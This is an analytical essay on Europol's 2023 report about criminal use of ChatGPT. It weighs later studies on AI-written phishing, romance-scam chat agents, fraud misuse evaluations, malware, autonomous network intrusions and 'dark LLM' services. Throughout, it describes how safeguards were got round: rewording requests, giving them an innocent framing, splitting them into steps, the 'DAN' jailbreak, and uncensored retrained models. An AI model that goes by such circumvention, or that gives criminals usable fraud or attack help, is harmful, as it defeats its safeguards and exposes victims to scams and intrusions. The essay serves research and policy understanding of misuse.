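# Europol's March 2023 report on ChatGPT and crime

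## How Europol tested ChatGPT and published the results

Europol's *ChatGPT: The impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement* is a 14-page report on how criminals could use AI chatbots and how police should prepare. Europol, the European Union's police agency, published it on 27 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main message is that ChatGPT already made several kinds of crime easier for people with little skill, including fraud, disinformation and writing malicious code, and that users could often get round the chatbot's protections with little effort. Europol expected later models to be more dangerous. The evidence came mostly from workshops in which Europol staff tried the chatbot.

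### Europol, its Innovation Lab and ChatGPT in early 2023

Europol, based in The Hague, mainly receives, shares and analyses police information, according to *How to request access to your personal data stored by Europol* by the digital-rights network EDRi. Monitoring new technology is a more recent task. On 8 October 2019, the EU's justice and home affairs ministers backed the creation of an Innovation Lab at Europol that "could act as an observatory of new technological developments", a phrase that appears in the Council of the European Union's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2020).

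The Lab had a small team of sixteen, according to a September 2023 progress report to Europol's management board (Europol, 2023). The team also ran software projects for national police forces and looked after research networks. The Lab had already covered deepfakes and the metaverse, and it started a new series of short reports, the Tech Watch Flash, for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in answer to a request, or prompt. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, correcting it each time, until its output follows the patterns of human writing and reproduces much of the information in that text. They then tune it to be useful in conversation. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this when it launched ChatGPT. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user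 and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to build a scoring system and adjusted the chatbot towards answers that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT's safeguards included the human feedback just described, which OpenAI credited with large reductions in harmful answers, and a separate moderation filter. Europol said the filter checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. A polite email asking an accountant to pay an invoice contains none of these, so the filter was probably of little use against fraud, and preventing it depended mainly on the trained refusals. OpenAI admitted at launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the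 filter would miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text. People had also begun to write jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model ignore its safeguards.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" based on GPT-3.5. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* reports that paying subscribers got access to a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Europol had already held its workshops using GPT-3.5, and it published its report thirteen days after GPT-4's release.

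### The workshops and the GPT-4 check

The participants worked in operational analysis, serious and organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and IT at Europol. In hands-on sessions, they gave ChatGPT tasks that a criminal or a police officer might want help with and observed how it behaved. They picked ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used public chatbot. They collected "use cases", meaning things the model could help someone do, such as drafting a fraudulent email or explaining how to break into a house.

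After GPT-4 came out, Europol retested the criminal use cases from GPT-3.5 on the new model. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced.

Europol's finding and the improvement OpenAI had just announced can both be true. OpenAI reported in *GPT-4* that the new model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content, after more than 50 outside experts had helped to attack it. OpenAI measured how often the model answered such requests, while Europol reported only whether a use case worked, without defining "worked". A request that GPT-4 refused nine times and answered on the tenth might have counted. Some of the use cases may not have looked like disallowed content in the first place. Europol also described checking only use cases that had already succeeded on GPT-3.5, which can show that old weaknesses remained but not how the two models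 compared over the whole range of harmful requests. OpenAI itself wrote that bad behaviour had become harder to elicit but remained possible, and that jailbreaks still existed.

Europol's public report omits most of the information a reader would need to judge the strength of these findings. It does not give the number of workshops, participants or prompts. It also gives no success rates, so a reader cannot tell whether ChatGPT refused often or rarely. None of the workshop prompts or answers are included. The footnotes mostly cite company pages and news articles, and none cites an academic paper.

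There is also no comparison with a search engine, and I​t is the omission that matters most for the report's argument.

Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT offered was already "freely available on the internet", but argued that the chatbot made this information quicker and easier to use by giving specific steps and answering follow-up questions. That may well be right, but Europol reported only on what ChatGPT provided. Measuring what researchers call uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get without it, also requires testing what that person could do without the model.

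Europol worried most about the person who "knows nothing about a particular crime area", but its testers were specialists in crime. An expert in cybercrime knows which questions to ask and can spot wrong answers, which ChatGPT often gave in early 2023. A beginner might have got much less out of the same model. The workshops could not settle this because, as far as Europol disclosed, no beginners took part.

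Some of the missing detail may be in a "longer and more in-depth version" that Europol wrote for law enforcement only. Europol listed the two versions as separate publications in its September progress report. There is a decent reason to keep working prompts out of a public document, since criminals could copy them, but it is harder to see how publishing the number of workshops or participants would have done harm.

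A few more details of the findings came out through the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states meet. Europol sent the public report to the national delegations on 4 May 2023, and four days later the Council's presidency circulated its own summary in *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023). The summary listed the online grooming of children, a term that does not appear in the public report, among the possible abuses. It also gave a fuller list of police uses: helping officers who investigate an unfamiliar kind of crime, research in open sources, intelligence analysis and the building of investigative tools. Europol had set out to explore both criminal and police uses, but the public report has little on police uses beyond its recommendations. The presidency did not explain where its additions came from, though the restricted version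 of the report is a plausible source.

Europol called the report "a first exploration of this emerging field" and its examples "by no means exhaustive". The method was reasonable for a first exploration. If a handful of police specialists can get a chatbot to help with a crime, then such help is possible, and a police force may want to know that before anyone has run a controlled study. The workshops cannot show how often criminals succeed with ChatGPT or how much crime results.

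### Loose ends in the technical background

The background chapter shows signs of haste. It opens with a box defining artificial intelligence, neural networks, deep learning, and supervised and unsupervised learning, captioned "Definitions provided by ChatGPT." The definitions are unremarkable and roughly right. On the next page, Europol cautioned that ChatGPT gives plausible-sounding answers "that are often inaccurate or wrong", but it did not mention whether anyone had checked the definitions.

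Europol also wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on "over 45 terabytes of text from the internet". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on an earlier model, GPT-3, gives a matching figure, but for the text collected before filtering. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept the pages that most resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, about an eightieth of the original size. It then added a smaller collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. GPT-3 processed less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages during training. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI gave no figure for the amount of training text.

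Europol also made smaller errors. It described the first training stage as predicting "missing words", while OpenAI describes its GPT models as predicting the next word. It called reinforcement learning from human feedback a form of supervised learning, but supervised learning is only the first step of that process. These errors don't affect the findings about crime, but they make the report a poor source on how language models work.

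### From the report to the headlines

Europol's press release of the same day, which Euro Security's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023) reprints in full, was sharper than the report. The report groups the crimes under two headings, one for fraud, impersonation and social engineering (deceiving people rather than breaking into machines) and one for cybercrime. It covers disinformation and terrorism together in a few paragraphs at the end of the first. The press release lists three crime areas, including disinformation but not terrorism.

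The most widely repeated phrase from the report was "grim outlook". It occurs once, in the passage on malicious code, where Europol wrote that ChatGPT's tools were "still quite simple" but that criminals were already exploiting it and the tools would inevitably improve. In the Euro Security reprint, the phrase refers to criminal use of language models in general, and the remark about simple tools is missing. The press release is worded more carefully than the report on one point, referring to "potential exploitation" by criminals where the report refers to "active exploitation" by threat actors.

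Journalists then disagreed about whether Europol had described crimes or predicted them. The Business Standard's *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook*, a Reuters story, referred only to "potential misuse". An AFP story, which SecurityWeek ran as *‘Grim’ Criminal Abuse of ChatGPT is Coming, Europol Warns*, described the abuse as still to come. Computer Weekly's *Europol warns cops to prep for malicious AI abuse* presented the report as advice to police, which is close to what Europol had intended.

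Other outlets reported that criminals were already using ChatGPT. The headline of SC Media's *Cybercrime, fraud using ChatGPT on the rise, says Europol* implies a trend, though Europol had published no counts that could show one. TechRadar's *Europol warns ChatGPT is being used to commit crime* departs furthest from Europol's text. Europol had written that someone *could* use ChatGPT to learn about burglary, terrorism, cybercrime and child sexual abuse, but TechRadar wrote that criminals "are using it" for these things. Computing's *Europol* notes that Europol had mentioned no specific incidents, then in the same sentence lists three categories of crime "where ChatGPT is being exploited to cause harm".

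These reporters had some basis for what they wrote. Europol wrote in the report that criminals "were fast seen coming up with concrete criminal exploitations" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and TechRadar quoted the line. But Europol named no case, suspect or victim. Its most detailed example came from a December 2022 blog post by the security company Check Point, whose researchers had used ChatGPT to build a demonstration attack.

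The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news that separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor lists *Europol Warns of Criminal Exploitation of ChatGPT and LLMs* as a hazard because the coverage reported no specific harm that had already happened. An AI system wrote that assessment, and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it carries little authority. However, it reflects what Europol had documented by March 2023 more accurately than several of the headlines did.

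## Phishing, impersonation and disinformation

The first group of crimes in Europol's report relies on ChatGPT's ability to write fluent text. Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender, such as a bank or a colleague, to obtain money, passwords or data. Europol argued that in the past, recipients could often spot a mass-produced phishing email by its spelling and grammar mistakes or its vague content. ChatGPT removes the mistakes, so even a criminal with "only a basic grasp of the English language" can pose convincingly as an organisation or a person.

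Europol also said that criminals can use the model to adapt the same approach to investment offers or CEO fraud, in which they pose as a company's executive to get an employee to transfer money or data. The model can imitate a particular person's writing style and respond to a victim's replies in context. It can also write fake social media comments that make a fraudulent investment look popular. Europol concluded that criminals could now produce this kind of fraud faster, "much more authentically" and on a larger scale. The only source it cited for the whole argument was a report on malicious prompts by the security company WithSecure.

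Those claims about quality and cost suggest that more people will fall for the fraud, but each of these three claims needs its own evidence. Cheaper writing saves a criminal money but may not deceive anyone new, and a flawless email can still fail because the sender's address looks wrong.

### The cost of a tailored message

The evidence on cost is the strongest. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to one target, for more than 600 British Members of Parliament. GPT-4 wrote a short program to collect each MP's Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 condensed the page into a biography. Hazell also asked GPT-4 what makes a spear-phishing email effective, then put the advice and the biography into one prompt. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models.

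Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and finished the main steps in a few hours. That makes the exercise better evidence about beginners than Europol's workshops, where specialists did the testing. Hazell judged the emails realistic, though he conceded that parts could seem exaggerated or contrived. He never sent them, so the exercise did not test whether an MP would have opened one.

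An attacker who has to research each victim by hand will bother only with the richest or most powerful. Hazell argued that if tailoring messages costs almost nothing, it becomes worthwhile to target ordinary people too.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a system that searched the web for a target, wrote a profile and sent a personalised email. Researching and writing by hand took them about 34 minutes per target, while the automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. It found accurate and useful information for 88% of the targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, though the targets had made this easier by stating their university and field of work when they signed up. The team also calculated that AI could make large phishing campaigns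 up to 50 times more profitable, but this estimate comes from an economic model, not from records of what criminals earned.

### Whether people click

The same experiment tested the emails on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities and randomly assigned to four groups. An ordinary phishing email, adapted from real spam, got 12% to click a link. An email by human experts got 54% to click, as did the fully automated AI emails. AI emails that a person could correct got 56%.

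The experiment shows that an automated system can get results similar to a competent human attacker's, at least with students and researchers who expected marketing emails. The equal scores don't necessarily mean that the model wrote as well as the experts, because everyone in the experts' group received the same email, an invitation to join research projects, while the AI system wrote a separate one for each person. The groups were also small, at about 25 people each, so a single click changed a group's score by about four percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

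The participants' explanations are relevant to Europol's point about grammar. They trusted the spelling, grammar and layout of the AI and expert emails about equally. About 40% of respondents in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use an unfamiliar domain, a problem that better writing would not have fixed.

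GPT-3.5, the model in Europol's workshops, was probably less capable than the later models Heiding and colleagues used. They cite several studies from the previous year in which AI emails needed human editing to match those of experts. They judged that 71% of their own AI emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of a set from 2023. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so that set may have been tiny. In March 2023 Europol called AI phishing emails "already worryingly sophisticated", a description that fits the later models better.

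A much larger study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), covered about 9,000 people at a large university. It also found that AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals, according to the summary in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). "Lateral" means that the emails came from inside the organisation, so recipients already had some reason to trust the sender.

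The evidence on text messages is weaker. In the pilot study *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people ranked messages tailored to them and indicated which ones they would click. They said they would click 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of those written by novice students under time pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants could not tell which messages a person had written.

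Europol had in mind criminals with weak English, but none of these experiments compared the phishing emails such people write with and without a chatbot. The experiments involved phishing experts and communications professionals, who were not the people making the spelling mistakes. A poor writer probably gains more from the model than a good one does, but these studies did not measure how much more.

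Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, studied older people, a more vulnerable group. They first put 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 helped least, while each of the other four complied with at least one kind of request at least 70% of the time. The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link.

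The 11% is the share of volunteers who clicked. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and only about 4.5% of the emails worked. Clicking led straight to a page that explained the study, so it is unknown whether the twelve would have gone on to hand over money or a password. The experiment had no comparison group with human-written emails, so it cannot show that AI made the seniors easier to deceive. However, Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual.

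The differences between models are also uncertain. The 91 emails from Meta's model drew eight of the twelve clicks, and the 33 from OpenAI's drew none. But a model whose emails drew clicks 4.5% of the time would still get none from a batch of 33 about one time in five.

More personal detail may not always help the attacker. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment on workplace phishing, starts from the observation that a message has to fit the recipient's job and relationships, and that a wrong detail can expose it. Phishing emails also have to get past filters. Heiding and colleagues had to tone down the ordinary phishing message they first wanted to use because several email services blocked it. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails when asked whether each looked suspicious. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the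 test, but that is too small a sample to predict how often it would raise false alarms in a busy inbox.

### Fraud by conversation

Europol's remark that ChatGPT could "respond to messages in context" matters most for scams that unfold over weeks. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust. Most of that work is typing scripted messages, which a language model could do instead.

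The researchers also ran a week-long experiment on the trust-building stage. They told 22 participants that they would be chatting with two people, but one was an AI agent. The participants trusted the agent more, and 46% (about ten people) complied with its request, compared with 18% (about four) for the human operator. The result is striking, but the group was very small, and the researchers had not screened participants for wealth and loneliness, as real scammers do.

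According to Gressel and colleagues, scam operations already used language models widely, including for translation. This directly supports Europol's point about language barriers. But their interviews cannot establish how many victims the models added, since the gangs already ran very profitable scams with human labour. OpenAI's moderation filter and two other popular filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers tested, because friendly chat contains nothing they are designed to detect.

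### Police assessments and reported losses

Europol returned to the subject in its regular cybercrime reports. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime, accelerated partly by generative AI. Criminals outside the EU use AI to personalise their stories, impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, and make CEO fraud more realistic. They also use it to write call-centre scripts, and voice chatbots screen potential victims before a human takes over. Apart from the use of voice, much of this matches what Europol predicted in 2023.

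These are judgements by police analysts, based on reports from national forces and industry. They carry some weight because the analysts see cases that outsiders do not, but Europol did not count AI-assisted frauds or estimate the money lost to them. Its firmest numbers on fraud are about equipment. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran about 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold large numbers of phone cards, with 40,000 cards in use. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. A fraudster who wants to post fake comments under an investment offer needs accounts like these as well as a chatbot.

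In the United States, the FBI counts AI-related losses separately. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints from the public about internet crime. Of the $20.9 billion in losses reported in 2025, the FBI linked $893 million, or about 4%, to AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
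| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

Europol's argument seems strongest for business email compromise, which includes CEO fraud, because a single well-written email can bring in a large sum. Yet this crime has the lowest AI share in the table. Criminals may have been doing well enough without AI, or victims may not have noticed it. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the figures depend on complainants mentioning AI, and someone who pays a convincing invoice has no reason to suspect a chatbot. The statistics will therefore miss more AI writing as it becomes more convincing. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved.

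The numbers are also too broad because they include cloned voices and fake celebrity videos, while Europol's 2023 argument was about text. They are not evidence that a fraud would have failed without AI. The FBI began separating AI complaints only in 2025, so the numbers can't be used to identify a trend.

Researchers have tried to infer AI's effect from the overall volume of attacks, which is even weaker evidence. Hazell cites the security company Darktrace, which claimed that novel social engineering attacks on its customers rose by 135% between January and February 2023 and attributed the rise to the spread of ChatGPT. The timing fits, but a one-month rise could have many causes.

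### Disinformation and terrorist propaganda

Europol also called ChatGPT "ideal for propaganda and disinformation purposes" because users could generate and spread messages for any narrative with little effort. Its main source was a January 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts asked ChatGPT to write about each of 100 false narratives from the company's database, and it produced false or misleading text for 80 of them.

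The test showed that ChatGPT's safeguards against disinformation were poor. It did not include showing the text to readers, so it could not show whether the text would convince anyone. It also did not compare ChatGPT with a paid human propagandist, who could have written on all 100 topics too, but more slowly.

Europol added that people might find such text more credible because a machine wrote it and machines can seem objective. It cited a Fortune article on ChatGPT and propaganda. The idea is plausible when someone asks a chatbot a question directly. It is less relevant to propaganda on social media, where the operators usually want readers to think a person wrote the post.

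Europol suggested that ChatGPT could help people learn about terrorist financing or anonymous file sharing, and make it easier to spread terrorist content and hate speech. It cited no source on terrorism and named no group that had used ChatGPT in these ways.

### Reaching and persuading people

AI lets a propagandist write a thousand posts with almost no effort, but it helps much less with finding an audience. The propagandist still needs accounts to publish the posts and readers who might change their minds.

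A campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 illustrates the problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the accounts criticised Western countries and promoted a think tank. OpenAI first investigated AI-generated social media posts, then found a website of copied, falsely attributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences. The operators also borrowed the names of real researchers to gain credibility, the opposite of the approach Europol described.

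OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. Its reports can show how campaigns work, but not how common or successful they are.

A propaganda post has to persuade people as well as reach them. The AI agent that Gressel and colleagues tested won people's trust over a week of private chat, but those people had signed up for the conversation. Propagandists on social media have a harder task because most people scroll past a post and few stay to argue with it.

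## Crime instructions, malicious code and safeguards

Europol's broadest claim was that ChatGPT made it "significantly easier" to understand and commit many kinds of crime, even though the same information was already online. With a search engine, beginners have to find the right pages, decide which ones to trust and fit them together, perhaps without knowing the technical term to search for. A chatbot does much of this for them, and they can ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. Europol called this way of learning "explorative communication" and ranked it among the technology's greatest effects.

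The workshops did not measure how much ChatGPT adds to what a criminal can already do with a search engine. Researchers could test this by giving one group a search engine and another group a search engine and a chatbot, then comparing how far each got with a harmless stand-in for the crime. Even if the second group got clearly further, the test would cover only part of what a criminal needs. Someone who has learned how identity theft works still needs stolen data, accounts to receive the money and the nerve to go through with it.

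### How easily the safeguards failed

Europol was inconsistent about how often ChatGPT would answer requests that could help a criminal. In the background chapter, users could get round the safeguards "in some cases". In the next chapter they could do so "fairly easily", and in the passage on malicious code it was "trivial" once they had split a request into steps. Without refusal rates, we can't tell which description is most accurate.

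According to Europol, users could often get past a refusal by rewording a request or splitting it up. Europol also described the best-known jailbreak, "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a set of instructions meant to make ChatGPT answer anything. OpenAI blocked it and had to keep blocking the new versions users wrote, none of which worked when Europol was writing.

### Fourteen models and three kinds of fraud

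The closest later test of these claims comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models for help with romance scams, CEO fraud and identity theft. Police and policy experts helped design the scenarios.

Each conversation had twelve prompts, with an opening question and a follow-up for each of six stages, from planning the crime to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The team stated the criminal purpose openly in some conversations and asked for the same information with an innocent explanation, such as research for a security presentation, in others. They also varied the skill of the imagined criminal and added simple jailbreak instructions to some conversations. In total, the team ran 1,674 conversations, which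 produced 20,088 graded answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded each answer on two six-point scales. One measured how close the answer came to material a criminal could use, and the other whether it offered more than a web search. The middle row below is the remainder after subtracting the published shares for low and high scores from 100%.

| Score | Usable material | Share of answers | Information | Share of answers |
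|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic text | 88.5% | Refusal or no better than a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find information | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave limited help. That seems right for usable material, but the information scores give Europol's report more support. About a third of the answers scored three or higher, meaning they at least organised information more efficiently than a person searching by hand. This is close to what Europol meant by explorative communication. Europol had written that ChatGPT would help criminals "better understand and subsequently carry out" crimes, and the test supports the claim about understanding crimes more than the claim about carrying them out.

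The averages also include many conversations in which the user announced a plan to commit fraud, and a sensible criminal would not announce it. Requests that sounded harmless scored 0.86 points higher on usable material and 1.20 points higher on information than openly criminal ones. The gap was widest for identity theft. The models refused almost every openly criminal request, and the average information score was 1.25, compared with 2.39 when the same questions sounded legitimate.

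This supports Europol's point about rewording. It doesn't show whether splitting a request works, because both versions divided the crime into the same stages and differed only in the stated purpose. The simple jailbreak instructions made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that anyone could get past the safeguards by pasting in a ready-made text. Mai and colleagues expected more sophisticated attacks to work better but didn't test them.

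Safeguards mattered more than the size or age of the model. Two of the fourteen were small, freely downloadable "uncensored" models, which someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. Of their answers, 22.5% contained ready-to-use material or better. Their answers still included ethical advice. One response to a request for realistic backstories for fake dating profiles advised the user to be "authentic and honest", but GPT-4.1 graded it as ready to use.

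The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of models. Mai and colleagues list 30 set-ups, 17 of which are Anthropic's Claude models run with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least help of all fourteen models when requests sounded harmless. A criminal can pick the most helpful model, so the average across models is a poor guide to the help that criminal would get.

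The test also has gaps on the points most important to Europol's claim. Mai and colleagues did not measure what a search would have found, but relied on experts to judge it. They wrote every prompt in advance, so the test did not include follow-up questions based on the model's previous answers, the main advantage Europol described. No beginners took part. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results cannot show how GPT-3.5 would have scored in March 2023, when its safeguards may well have been weaker.

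### Malicious code

Europol said ChatGPT could write only basic malicious tools, such as fake login pages and simple scripts, but thought this was enough to let "someone without technical knowledge" attack a victim's computer. It added that GPT-4 was better at correcting programming mistakes, which would help beginners most, and that skilled criminals could use it to refine or automate more sophisticated attacks.

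Europol also wrote that "malicious actors" had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware. It then cited as evidence a demonstration attack by Check Point, described in *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022). The researchers made it a rule to write no code themselves. ChatGPT wrote a phishing email and the code hidden in its attachment. Codex, a separate OpenAI system for programming, wrote the program that gave the attacker remote control, though Europol credited the whole attack to ChatGPT. The researchers decided what to ask for, requested improvements and assembled the parts, all of which takes knowledge that a beginner lacks. They also noted that simple precautions would stop the attack.

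Better evidence was available. In January 2023, more than two months before Europol's report, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three cases from criminal forums:

- One user posted a simple program for stealing files, which he had made with ChatGPT. He had already shared other hacking tools, so he was no beginner.
- Another posted an encryption tool and called it the first script he had ever written. Check Point thought that someone could turn it into ransomware after fixing its errors.
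- A third showed how to use ChatGPT to build a dark-web marketplace, and published code for looking up cryptocurrency prices.

The second case fits Europol's argument best. The author, known as USDoD, apparently could not program, and an OpenAI model helped him finish a tool. But he was already an established criminal who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, so ChatGPT gave him a new skill rather than bringing him into cybercrime. Check Point named no victim of any of the tools and called them "pretty basic". The security writer Schneier (2023), in *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, was similarly unimpressed by the code but thought it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

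Much larger studies of criminal forums have since cast doubt on the idea that AI turns beginners into hackers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, started with 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI-related terms, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had lowered the skill barrier. Skilled users asked chatbots to check errors and write routine code. Beginners got little from chatbots because they could already obtain ready-made attack scripts, which were easier to use than code they had to debug.

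Europol compared ChatGPT with searching the internet for information, but overlooked that a would-be hacker in 2023 could also buy a finished tool or hire someone to run the attack. Hughes and colleagues also argue that newcomers join forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't offer, as well as for knowledge.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, reports similar findings. Most discussion of AI concerned the tools and abilities a fraudster needs beforehand. At the stages of carrying out a fraud and extracting the proceeds, only eight of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime.

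Forum posts are an imperfect record because people boast in them and successful criminals may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups and state hackers, who have more money and skill to put into AI.

### AI-assisted attacks since 2025

AI companies have reported more serious misuse than the forums suggest. Mai and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic (August 2025) and OpenAI (October 2025) of people using AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign that it said was orchestrated by AI.

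Hughes and colleagues write that the spies in Anthropic's account used AI to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale and did not invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. They are wary of such reports because companies rarely publish the underlying data, and security firms have a commercial reason to make small experiments look like major threats.

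The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to measure how far a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

By December the institute had a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2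 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder who spent 15 hours testing its systems.

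Even so, models have become far more capable since 2022, when Check Point's researchers had to request each piece of code and put the attack together themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra planned its own route and built or repaired its own tools. Europol expected AI to automate sophisticated attacks, and models have since become able to do so. A beginner who could use such a model without its safeguards would need far less skill than the forum users of 2023.

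To get a model that would help, a criminal would still have to defeat the safeguards on a commercial model or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest advances as quickly.

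Real-world attacks also appear to be increasing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, in early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have attempted by hand.

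The attackers used software built for security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, which resembles Europol's argument about information. The NCSC also said that standard security measures would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were easy to detect for now.

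### Dark LLMs

Europol's most specific prediction was about "dark LLMs", chatbots that criminals would offer without safeguards or train on harmful material. It thought they might become "a key criminal business model of the future". WormGPT and FraudGPT, the best-known examples, went on sale in July 2023, four months after the report.

The first part of the prediction therefore came true quickly, but the products were mostly less impressive than their names suggested. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services, many of them costing around $100 a month. They obtained samples of nine and investigated which models they used. Two ran on GPT-3.5, the model Europol had used in its workshops. One of these, BadGPT, charged $120 a month, although ChatGPT users had the same model for free. Two more services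 used other OpenAI models, and another appeared to use a freely available version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards.

Sellers generally wrote instructions for an existing model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Lin and colleagues found that two of the services were good at producing malicious code that ran and evaded virus scanners.

Others may have defrauded their own customers. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access to either, and other buyers complained of the same. Lin and colleagues calculated that WormGPT had taken in more than $28,000 in two months, which they called "staggering". At the advertised price of €109 a month, that is fewer than 250 monthly payments, which is small by the standards of organised crime.

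Demand for dark LLMs seems to have stayed modest. Hughes and colleagues found that developers advertised new ones on most major forums until late 2024, and that many users asked for free access. But WormGPT never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time, and criminals who adopted AI mostly chose ordinary commercial products. Hughes and colleagues also saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm, which suggests that criminals could not easily buy a good chatbot without safeguards.

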